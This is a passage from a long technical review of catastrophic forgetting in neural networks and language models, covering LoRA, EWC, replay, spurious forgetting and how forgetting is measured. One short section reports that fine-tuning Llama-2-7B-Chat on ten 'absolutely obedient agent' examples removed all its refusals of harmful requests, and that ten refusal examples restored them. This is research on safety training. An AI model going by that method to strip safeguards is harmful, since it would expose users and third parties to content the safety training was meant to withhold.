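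Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training used English for some models and code, mathematics, German or Finnish for others. In the second half, all of them trained on three parts English to one part of the other material. The models that started with other material were worse at English at all three sizes. The amount of training data grew with model size, and Harwani and Zheng conclude that large models remain vulnerable when they lack enough capacity for their data.

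The training details make this doubtful. The models that started with English had English in 87.5 per cent of their training steps, compared with 37.5 per cent for the others, so the difference in results may come from the extra English training. It is also unclear whether the models were short of capacity. They were trained on only about 1.4 to 3 bytes of text per weight, which is less than one ordinary token, whereas the model that learned Spanish without losing English had been trained on 20 tokens per weight. The study shows that early training can hold back small networks, but it provides little evidence about whether large language models forget less.

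### Comparing models of different sizes

These studies all compare larger models with smaller ones, but they differ in almost everything else:

| Study | Size | Pretraining tokens per weight | When training on new data stopped | Learning rate | Did larger models forget less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Up to 64 times wider | None | After five passes | Best setting for each network | Yes with width, no with depth |
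| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion weights | About 100 | At the lowest loss on unseen new text | Lower for the two largest | Yes |
| Marek and colleagues, capacity tests | Up to 46 million weights | Varied | At a fixed loss on the new text | Varied in separate tests | Yes, at equal pretraining loss |
| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion weights | Not controlled | After one pass | Same recipe for all | Not consistently |

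The choice of stopping point alone can change whether larger models appear to forget less. If all models train for the same number of steps, a large model may learn more of the new task than a small one and forget more as a result. If they all stop at the same loss on the new task, the large model may get there sooner and forget less. Both comparisons are valid, and a learning–forgetting frontier for each model would show both.

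The choice of measure matters just as much. Loss on pretraining text averages over all of that text, so it can change smoothly with model size while individual abilities change in different directions. Tests of individual abilities can reveal those changes, but each result is noisier and depends more on the model family and the exact fine-tuning examples.

The evidence that larger models forget less is therefore strongest for models of up to about a billion parameters that learn a fixed amount of new text. For models with many billions of parameters, none of these studies varied size while holding constant the model family, the pretraining tokens per parameter and how much the model learned on the new task. A developer who moves from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one still has good reason to test for forgetting.

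## Do the methods that reduce forgetting keep their ranking in pretrained models?

On most of the small benchmarks, replay reduced forgetting more than EWC, and EWC led to less forgetting than using neither method. Developers fine-tuning pretrained models also have a newer option, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Researchers developed it to save memory and computation, but many practitioners also expect it to limit forgetting because it trains few weights.

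### How LoRA works

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, large tables that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning, often called full fine-tuning, can change every entry in every table. LoRA leaves each table W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two much smaller tables A and B:

output = (W + AB) x

In BERT-base, for example, W may have 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. If A has 768 rows and 8 columns, and B has 8 rows and 768 columns, the two together have only 12,288 entries, about 2 per cent as many. The number 8 is the rank of the correction. The procedure has four steps:

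1. Freeze all the original weights.
2. Choose a rank and the matrices to correct, and give each of them its own A and B. One of the two starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
3. Train only the A and B tables on the new data, plus a new output layer if the task needs one.
4. If desired, multiply A by B after training and add the result to W, so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

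The product AB has as many entries as W, so LoRA can still alter the effect of every weight in the matrices it corrects. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, conclude that LoRA is just as able to overwrite old knowledge as full fine-tuning. A low rank limits the correction to a few simple patterns, but LoRA, unlike EWC, includes no estimate of what the model needs for earlier tasks, so nothing steers those patterns away from it. The old benchmarks have no counterpart to LoRA because their networks start from random weights, which aren't worth freezing.

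### BERT and RoBERTa: little forgotten, little learned

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base on four tasks in a row, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Pandey repeated the comparison on RoBERTa-base and tested EWC on BERT in separate runs.

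The last column below gives the approximate average accuracy just after learning, calculated from the other two columns. It is the final average plus three quarters of the forgetting score, because only three of the four tasks can be forgotten.

| Model and method | Forgetting score | Final average accuracy | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 19.9 | 64.5 | about 79 |
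| BERT, EWC | 15.5 | 67.0 | about 79 |
| BERT, LoRA | 0.6 | 59.5 | about 60 |
| RoBERTa, full fine-tuning | 24.2 | 64.8 | about 83 |
| RoBERTa, LoRA | 1.7 | 59.3 | about 61 |

LoRA has by far the best forgetting score, but its final accuracy is the lowest and EWC's is the highest. The calculated column shows that the models trained with LoRA had learned far less to begin with, so they had very little to forget. Overall, they did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer, which would average about 60 per cent on the public validation data for these four tasks.

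The learning rate may be responsible. Pandey used the same rate for every method, 0.00002, which is common for full fine-tuning. Riemer and colleagues trained their LoRA models at five times that rate. A higher rate would probably have let BERT learn more with LoRA, and might also have made it forget more.

EWC may work better with a stronger penalty than Pandey used. Pandey tried three strengths, the strongest fifty times the weakest. Across that range, forgetting fell only from 16.4 to 15.5 points and final accuracy rose from 66.2 to 67.0 per cent, but both were still improving at the strongest setting. On split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias needed a penalty several orders of magnitude above the usual one. The EWC runs also used different random seeds from the other BERT runs, which makes small differences between them unreliable.

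Pandey also tested whether LoRA's low forgetting came from the low rank or from freezing the model. The forgetting score was 14.8 points when all but the last two of BERT's twelve layers were frozen. It fell to 5.2 when about 95 per cent of the weights were frozen, and to 3.1 when all twelve layers were frozen. Standard LoRA scored 2.6 in the same set of runs. Most of the reduction in forgetting therefore came from freezing, and little of it from the low rank.

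A low average can hide a large loss on one task. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, average forgetting with LoRA was 5.6 points, but accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell by about 36 points. Roughly 68 per cent of the pairs in that test do mean the same thing, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would also lose about 36 points. The drop may therefore reflect a change in the model's default answer more than a lost skill.

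### EWC and replay on Gemma and Llama

*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies on two much larger language models, Gemma-2 (9 billion weights) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Both models learned TRACE, a sequence of eight very different tasks, including Chinese stance detection, meeting summaries, code completion, arithmetic and German text simplification. Gemma also learned MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. Every run used LoRA, so "no remedy" here means LoRA alone.

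Ning and colleagues tested ordinary replay by mixing 2 or 10 per cent of each old task's training data into later training. They also developed a replay method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, many of which respond to a single concept. The method stores the model's internal activity on 200 training sequences from each old task, then penalises large changes to the model's features on those sequences while it learns later tasks. O-LoRA, which they also compared, adds a new low-rank correction for every task and keeps it at right angles to the earlier ones.

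Each cell gives the average score just after learning and then the final average, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Gemma, TRACE | Llama, TRACE | Gemma, MedCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56.4 → 37.9 | 60.7 → 55.6 | 66.7 → 48.2 |
| EWC | 58.4 → 52.4 | 57.8 → 56.4 | 65.3 → 47.7 |
| Replay, 2% | 57.7 → 53.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Replay, 10% | 57.6 → 54.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Feature replay | 57.0 → 55.9 | 61.3 → 60.1 | 66.2 → 62.0 |
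| O-LoRA | 64.8 → 62.7 | 62.8 → 60.2 | 57.6 → 50.9 |

In the first column, the methods rank as they did on the small benchmarks, with replay first, EWC second and training with neither method last. But 10 per cent replay ends only 1.8 points above EWC, and each method's results varied by about that much between runs. On split MNIST with a shared output layer, replay of generated digits beat EWC by about 70 points.

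EWC helped less in the other two columns. Without any method to reduce forgetting, Llama lost 5 points per task, compared with 18.5 for Gemma, so EWC had less forgetting to prevent. EWC cut Llama's loss to 1.4 points, but Llama learned the new tasks less well with it than with any other method tested, and the final score rose by less than a point. EWC had no benefit on MedCL, where Ning and colleagues kept the penalty strength they had chosen on TRACE. Chaudhry and colleagues had found similarly uneven results among small networks.

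A different penalty strength would not have solved the problem on TRACE. With a penalty 100 times stronger, Gemma kept 99 per cent of what it had learned, but its average score just after learning dropped to 41. At the strength the researchers chose, it learned normally and kept about 90 per cent.

Ning and colleagues attribute this partly to language models sharing weights among many unrelated concepts. They estimated how much protecting one task's most important neurons would also restrict the features another task relies on. They found that the second task's features would be restricted 91 to 96 per cent as much as the first task's own. When they protected features instead of neurons, the figure was 43 to 61 per cent. EWC can therefore identify weights that matter for an old task and, by protecting them, block changes that a new task needs. Neither estimate rules out other causes.

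EWC also becomes expensive at this scale. Its saved weights and importance scores took 6.5 gigabytes per task for Gemma, even with LoRA.

The first row of the table also shows that LoRA does not by itself protect a model from forgetting. Gemma lost 18.5 points per task with LoRA, compared with 0.6 for BERT. Ning and colleagues used a rank of 256 on all the main matrices, which left 864 million weights trainable. On TRACE, their learning rate was five times Pandey's. O-LoRA's performance depended heavily on the benchmark. It had the best final score on TRACE with both models, but on MedCL it was the worst at learning the new tasks and finished 11 points behind feature replay.

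### Replay without the original data

TRACE and MedCL measure how much a model forgets earlier tasks in a sequence. Riemer and colleagues instead measured vertical forgetting, the loss of general abilities, in four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on five tasks, such as writing headlines or simplifying a text, with only 1,000 examples per task. Before and after fine-tuning, they averaged the model's scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

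With LoRA alone, the models lost an average of 15.4 points of general ability, although LoRA trained fewer than 0.5 per cent as many weights as the model contained. The largest model lost the most, both in points and as a share of its starting score. It fell from 68.3 points to about 47, slightly below the smallest model's starting score. Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite trend in image classifiers. But Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in trials with the 3-billion-weight model and used it for all four models, so it may have been too high for the larger ones.

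In place of Qwen's own pretraining data, Riemer and colleagues mixed in passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and trained the model to predict them. They call this approximate replay. They combined it with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. These are averages over the four model sizes, in points:

| Web passages per training example | Strength of KL penalty | Loss of general ability | Gain on the new task |
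|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | None | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Approximate replay alone reduced forgetting about threefold, and replaying three passages per example with a weak KL penalty reduced it more than sevenfold. Neither noticeably reduced learning. Stronger penalties removed the remaining forgetting, but with a penalty of 0.01 the models gained only 1.5 points on the new task, and with 0.1 they hardly learned it. Without a penalty, replaying seven passages per example worked no better than replaying three.

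The KL penalty did surprisingly well without any old data. At 0.01 it left a loss of 1.2 points, compared with 5.4 for replay alone, though the model learned less. This matters for the ranking because the KL penalty is a close relative of EWC. For small changes to the weights, KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Δwᵀ F Δw

where F is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, computed once on the old task's data, while Riemer and colleagues measured the divergence itself throughout training. EWC's weak results therefore do not show that penalties in general fail in large models. The trouble may lie in its approximation. The Qwen experiments did not include EWC, though, and the Gemma and Llama experiments did not include a KL penalty, so the two have not met on equal terms here.

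The details of replay are not settled either, because these results differ from those of Marek and colleagues. Learning to predict substitute text helped the Qwen models, but it had made forgetting worse in Llama. Self-generated text, which had protected Llama, was too uniform to make much difference in Qwen. The studies used different models, tasks and training settings, and it is unclear which explains the disagreement.

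### When simple baselines match elaborate methods

For image models, the main question has been whether a pretrained network needs to replay stored data. Around 2022, researchers began publishing replay-free methods that freeze a vision transformer and learn prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the network receives along with the picture. L2P, one of the first, keeps a pool of prompts and picks the most suitable ones for each picture, so different tasks should use different prompts and not interfere with each other.

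Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, found that this is not how such methods succeed. After training on CIFAR-100, L2P used nearly the same prompts for every picture. When the researchers gave it and two similar methods a better way to tell the pictures apart, accuracy usually fell. A single prompt of 768 numbers, used for all tasks, averaged 69.4 per cent accuracy over nine image benchmarks, compared with 65.8 for L2P and 69.3 for the best of the elaborate methods, which trained about 500 times as many weights.

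They think all these methods succeed mainly because they train few weights. The network could not adapt to the new task if it had too few trainable weights, and it forgot the old tasks if it had too many. On most benchmarks, a wide range in between worked about equally well, which would explain why so many different designs reached similar scores. Adding EWC to the single prompt still raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks, so a developer can combine EWC with a mostly frozen model.

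An even simpler method keeps the whole network frozen. It averages the network's features over the training pictures of each class, stores that average, and gives a new picture the label of the class with the nearest average. Adding a class doesn't change the earlier averages. Accuracy on an old class can still fall when a similar class is added, but the order of the tasks doesn't affect the final result, which depends on how well pretraining had already separated the classes.

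These are final accuracies, in per cent, from Gok Yildirim, Yildirim and Vanschoren (2026), in *Pruned Adaptation Modules*. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet-R | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no remedy | 48.1 | 33.1 | 49.5 | 19.5 |
| Frozen network, class averages | 81.3 | 86.7 | 54.6 | 35.4 |
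| L2P | 80.1 | 61.6 | 70.9 | 30.1 |
| Pruned modules, smallest network | 88.5 | 83.7 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| Pruned modules, largest network | 93.8 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 77.2 |

The frozen network beat L2P by 25 points on the bird benchmark without learning any new features. Its pretrained features were evidently enough to distinguish the species. The frozen network lost to L2P by 16 points on ImageNet-R, where it needed to adapt. A high score on the bird benchmark therefore reflects the pretraining data more than a method's ability to learn without forgetting. Small benchmarks that start from random weights avoid this problem because a random network has no useful knowledge.

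The last two rows show a method that Gok Yildirim and colleagues propose as a stronger baseline. It uses a pretrained ResNet, an older kind of image network, and freezes all but the last block of layers. It gives each task its own copy of that block, reduced to a small fraction of its size, and freezes the copy when the task ends. The ResNets are smaller than the usual vision transformer, but the larger ResNets still beat all the methods in the comparison on all four datasets.

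But the comparison may overstate how well the method works. The program chooses one task's block for a whole batch of test images, picking the block that gives the most confident answers on average. If every image in a batch comes from the same task, as the researchers' test with known tasks seems to imply, the batch helps to reveal the task. That makes the benchmark closer to the easy version, in which the network is told the task.

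In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 19 continual learning methods into one software library and reproduced most of the published results to within 2 points. The methods' scores are therefore mostly repeatable, but depend heavily on how the tasks are arranged. Li and colleagues used the same five image datasets as Mehta and colleagues, in two versions. In the first, each dataset was a separate task. In the second, they shuffled the classes, so that one task might contain a digit, a dog and an aeroplane. RanPAC, which combines a frozen vision transformer with class averages, scored 87.1 per cent in the first version and 58.0 per cent in the second. The replay method iCaRL, with a small network trained from scratch, scored about 81 per cent in both, so it moved from behind RanPAC to well ahead of it. Two other replay methods lost 12 and 17 points when the classes were shuffled.

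EWC scored below 30 per cent in both versions, trailing replay as usual. But EWC and most of the replay methods started from random weights, so this result cannot show how the two approaches would rank on the same pretrained network. Where the library mixed pretrained and untrained networks, the starting weights often mattered more than the method used to reduce forgetting. After a single pass over CIFAR-10, EWC from random weights scored 10 per cent, which is chance, and iCaRL scored 43. L2P, which uses a pretrained transformer, reached 88 per cent without storing any old images.

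### Replay above EWC above nothing

The advantage of replaying old data has held up best. Feature-based replay finished 3.5 to 14.3 points above EWC in all three of Ning and colleagues' settings, and replay also beat EWC on the robot models of Liu and colleagues. It helped Qwen even when the replayed text only resembled the model's pretraining data. A plausible reason is that old examples show directly, at every step, what a change to the weights would damage, whereas EWC relies on an estimate made before the change.

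The size of replay's advantage over EWC does not carry over to pretrained models. In the one direct comparison above on the same language model, ordinary replay and EWC differed by less than 2 points. EWC's advantage over using no remedy is even less reliable. It was large for Gemma on TRACE, tiny for Llama, and absent on MedCL.

LoRA doesn't rank consistently among the methods. When it was used alone, BERT showed almost no forgetting, but Gemma and Qwen lost more than 15 points. These studies differed in rank, learning rate, amount of training and the abilities tested, and none tuned the learning rate separately for each method. A lower learning rate can reduce both learning and forgetting, so the ranking could change if each method used its own best learning rate and the methods were compared across the full trade-off between learning and forgetting.

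## When a pretrained model fails at an old task, has it lost the ability?

A model can fail at an old task because it has lost the knowledge it needs or because it no longer applies knowledge it still has. When accuracy on a pair of digits in split MNIST falls from 95 to 55 per cent, researchers usually conclude that the network has lost what it knew about them. The difference matters to anyone who fine-tunes models, because a model has to relearn lost knowledge from old data, while unused knowledge might return with a better prompt or very brief training.

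Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023) that fine-tuning skews how a language model infers from the prompt which task the user wants, but leaves its abilities in place. In their account, a different prompt can therefore get the model to use an ability that seemed lost.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the Qwen model that had received extra training on program code. Given an ordinary chat prompt, such a model might answer a question about the US president and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer somewhere inside the code, where the scoring program could not find it. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested this way, but much less when the prompt included a few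 examples of the expected format.

### Facts about people who do not exist

To control exactly what a model knew, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, gave it invented facts to learn. Their dataset describes 200,000 fictitious people by birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The experiment had four steps:

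1. Train a language model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of these people.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about the same people (task 0). The model learns how to answer questions, but no new facts.
3. Fine-tune it on questions about 20,000 new people (task 1), whose facts it also has to learn.
4. Take a copy of the model at any point, fine-tune the copy for one pass on half of the task 0 questions, and test it on the other half.

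The last step is the recovery test, which trains the model on facts about half of the people and tests it on facts about the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts in the test half could not relearn them from the training half.

Accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on task 1. In the recovery test, accuracy was still nearly 100 per cent after those 150 steps and 96 per cent at the end of task 1. The model had therefore lost only about 4 per cent of the old facts, although an ordinary test would have suggested that it had lost most of them. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and sum it up in a formula:

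task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment is the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. A model needs both alignment and knowledge to do well, so the plus sign doesn't mean literal addition. This model had nearly all the knowledge and still got about nine in ten answers wrong.

The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the task 0 fine-tuning had, which suggests that they mostly undid it. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the layers near the input. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried freezing those layers. These are the final accuracies, in per cent, for settings in which the model answered at least 99 per cent of the new questions correctly:

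| Method | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Replay of questions the model generated | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Replay again did better than EWC, and EWC did only slightly better than no remedy. Generated replay failed because fewer than a fifth of the generated questions were valid, distinct and true to the old data. Even replaying half of the old questions throughout task 1 left accuracy at 81 per cent, while a single pass over half of them afterwards brought it to 96. Repairing the forgetting worked better than trying to prevent it for the people in the old data, but the recovery test does not measure whether the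 repair lowered accuracy on the new ones.

Freezing layers helps less when a model has a lot to learn. On TRACE, the sequence of eight language tasks, freezing the lowest three layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model had to learn ten batches of edited facts, freezing three layers lowered its success rate from 62.5 to 53.8 per cent. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first batch, raised the success rate to 70.9 per cent.

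### Facts that return on their own

The recovery test uses old questions to bring back old answers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that training on new facts alone can sometimes bring them back too. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers to each question into two halves, one for each of two groups of people. For example, people in group A had hometowns from one half of the cities, and people in group B had hometowns from the other. A transformer first learned both groups together, then learned about new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

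Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then declined slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, with no collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a very small network that reproduces all three phases. Questions about hometowns resemble one another, so the network represents them similarly. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts all push toward the same half of the answers, and this push moves the representation of every similar question:

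change in an old fact's representation ≈ −α × average error signal from the new facts

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the questions have in common. Since all the A facts move together, they remain distinct from one another, but the network now scores answers from B's half higher than theirs. The network also rescales every representation to a fixed length, as transformers do, so when the common part is large, the part specific to each fact must be small. Once the network begins to learn the new people individually, the common part interferes with this learning, so training shrinks it again and the old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the permanent loss.

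The transformer behaved as this account predicts. When the researchers subtracted the average change in its outputs over the A facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, and tracked its recall of real facts it had answered correctly beforehand. In one run it learned about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and in another about real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts dropped in both runs but recovered only in the first. They suggest this is because a product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Most real facts have regularities like this, so developers probably can't count on forgotten facts returning on their own.

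The facts about products were still in the model, however. Palit and colleagues removed the largest single component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found a fast loss of use and a slow loss of knowledge in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the spellings. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but they could still read them. When the missing spellings appeared earlier in a sequence, the models predicted its ending almost as well as possible. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.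 The time until a model stopped producing the spellings varied with the inverse of the learning rate, and the time until it could no longer read them varied with the inverse square, so halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

### Counting questions instead of averaging them

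Average scores can also hide forgetting. If a model forgets one president and learns another, its average score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after further training, and counted how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Some answers change through luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may guess correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, and each question has k options, the expected share of lucky changes in either direction is

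(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

With four options and 60 per cent accuracy both times, this comes to 0.4 / 3 × 0.4, or about 5 per cent of all questions. Harmon and colleagues subtract this from both counts. These are some of the results, in per cent of all questions, with the net change calculated from the other two columns:

| Model and further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
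|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, training on reasoning about code | 17.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |

Llama's average hardly changed, but about one answer in nine went from right to wrong. The losses and gains were also concentrated in different subjects. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B went from right to wrong on 16.5 per cent of the questions about sports and films, and from wrong to right on 5.2 per cent. In mathematics, it went from right to wrong on 4.2 per cent and from wrong to right on 19.0 per cent.

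The models generated their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would give some different answers on a second run. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, gives a rough idea of how many, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that it hardly differs from the model it started from. Its counts were only 1.3 and 1.4 per cent. Weaker models may be less consistent, but randomness is unlikely to explain most of the changes in the table.

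A model's answers can also switch between right and wrong during a single training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models at several points during training and found that the final model got up to 25 per cent of a benchmark's questions wrong after an earlier version had solved them. Some of those earlier successes were probably luck, and testing more versions makes a lucky success more likely.

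Counting answers corrects for gains that hide losses, but Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish lost knowledge from a changed way of answering. For example, the model in the last row of the table often put its answer inside Python code. Even with such cases included, they found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than most continual learning papers report.

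### Words missing from the new data

A language model's last layer holds a list of numbers for each token, called its output embedding. To score a token, the model multiplies this list by its internal representation of the text so far. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data.

The cause lies in how training treats a token that never appears. If h is the representation of the text so far and p the probability the model gives to a token, the slope of the error for that token's embedding is

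(p − 1) × h if the token is the correct one, and p × h otherwise

Training moves the embedding against this slope. A token that never appears is never the correct answer, so every step pushes its score down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's slope by its typical size, so a tiny push that always points the same way still produces a full-sized step.

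Han and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean text and froze different groups of weights. Freezing the affected output embeddings prevented 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting in five settings and did not impair learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network prevented at most about 12 per cent. The researchers could also rank the risk of forgetting before training by counting how often tokens that were rare in the new data appeared in the old text. For one model, these tokens made up 34 per cent of the old text when the new material was mathematics, 56 per cent when it was code and 63 per cent when it was Korean. The model's loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively.

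Changing Adam to take smaller steps on these embeddings prevented 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights, but editing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5 per cent. The damage may start in the output layer, but correcting that layer afterwards is evidently not enough. Where the damage occurs also depends on the data. When two Pythia models learned from English instructions, which use familiar words, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3 per cent of the forgetting.

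When a network with a shared output layer learns sevens in Split MNIST, every example lowers the score of the digit 1. Language models similarly learn to avoid answers that have stopped appearing in training, though they choose from a far larger set.

### Relearned, or simply easy to learn?

Zheng and colleagues also give a safety example using Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first refused every request in a test of harmful instructions. After they trained it for ten passes over ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals from the original model, and its refusal rate on the test rose back to about 99 per cent.

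Ten examples seem unlikely to replace extensive safety training, so the model had probably kept much of what it learned. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and the same ten examples might have taught it to a model without any safety training. Finding out would require trying the examples on such a model. The test would also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

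The invented biographies avoid this problem because a model can't infer a made-up person's birthday, however easily it learns the task format. Most abilities are not lists of arbitrary facts, so they need a different control, such as giving the same few examples to a comparable model that never learned the task. The fast relearning in Liu and colleagues' robot models is ambiguous because the newer tasks resembled the older ones. Tests without retraining, such as a new prompt or Luo and colleagues' reading test, avoid this ambiguity.

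Restoring a fine-tuned model's performance is weak evidence that it kept an old ability if the repair could have supplied that ability. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) take the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones, keep its largest components and discard the rest. Across two models and seven fine-tuning tasks, this recovered about 81 per cent of the lost performance and kept 97 per cent of the performance on the new tasks. However, discarding part of the difference moves the weights back toward the original model, which still had the abilities. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach a small extra network that brings fine-tuned models back to 93 per cent of their original scores on general tasks. They developed it with labelled examples of such tasks, so some of the recovered ability may come from the extra network.

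Palit and colleagues' edit also moves the weights back toward the original, but a random edit of the same size had no effect. Oddly, they restored old facts by removing the largest component of each update, while Abro and Tahir restored old abilities by keeping the largest components. The studies used different models and tasks, and the harmful part of an update may not always be in the same components.

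### Small networks do it too

Standard benchmarks can reveal the same effect if researchers score them differently. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) propose retraining a network on up to ten examples of each old task before testing it on that task. They tried this with networks trained sequentially on the tasks in split MNIST, split CIFAR-100 and rotated MNIST. Without a remedy for forgetting, accuracy on old tasks was often close to chance. After five examples, it had nearly returned to its earlier level and approached that of networks trained with replay.

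They also gave the networks the same number of examples from later tasks in the sequence, which the networks had not yet learned. Accuracy rose much less on these than on the old tasks, so the networks had kept something from the original training. This scoring changes how the remedies compare. Replay loses most of its lead over using no remedy, and EWC turns out to make networks worse at learning new tasks as the sequence gets longer.

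Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measured how much information about old tasks remains in a network's features. They froze the network after each task, trained a new output layer on old data, and compared its accuracy with that of the network's own output layer. The new layer lost much less accuracy on old tasks, both in networks trained from scratch and in pretrained ones. A small amount of replay protected the features, but the network's own output layer needed far more. With only a few stored pictures, many boundaries between the classes fit them perfectly, and most of these misclassify other old pictures.

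Pretrained networks lost almost nothing by this measure, even with very little replay. This may be partly because their features were already useful before they learned any of the tasks, as in Gok Yildirim and colleagues' test of a frozen network on bird species.

The effect is also older than large language models. Palit and colleagues cite work from the 1980s and 1990s in which small networks quickly relearned forgotten associations, and training on unrelated associations could restore the forgotten ones. Their transformer and the one in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment also started from random weights and learned artificial data. Small experiments can therefore reproduce this feature of forgetting in large models, but a standard forgetting score does not reveal it, because the score counts unused and lost abilities the same way.

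## Can a small experiment be designed to predict forgetting in large models?

To predict forgetting in large pretrained models, a researcher can find a pattern in a large model, build a small network with the features that seem to cause it, run the experiments that would take too much compute at full size, and check the answer on the large model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used this method to find out why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Permuted MNIST and split CIFAR, by contrast, were not designed to imitate the fine-tuning of a large pretrained model.

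### The pattern in the large models

SFT trains a model on fixed answers. In the kind of reinforcement learning studied here, the model writes several answers of its own, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers call the model's own answers on-policy data because they come from the current version of the model.

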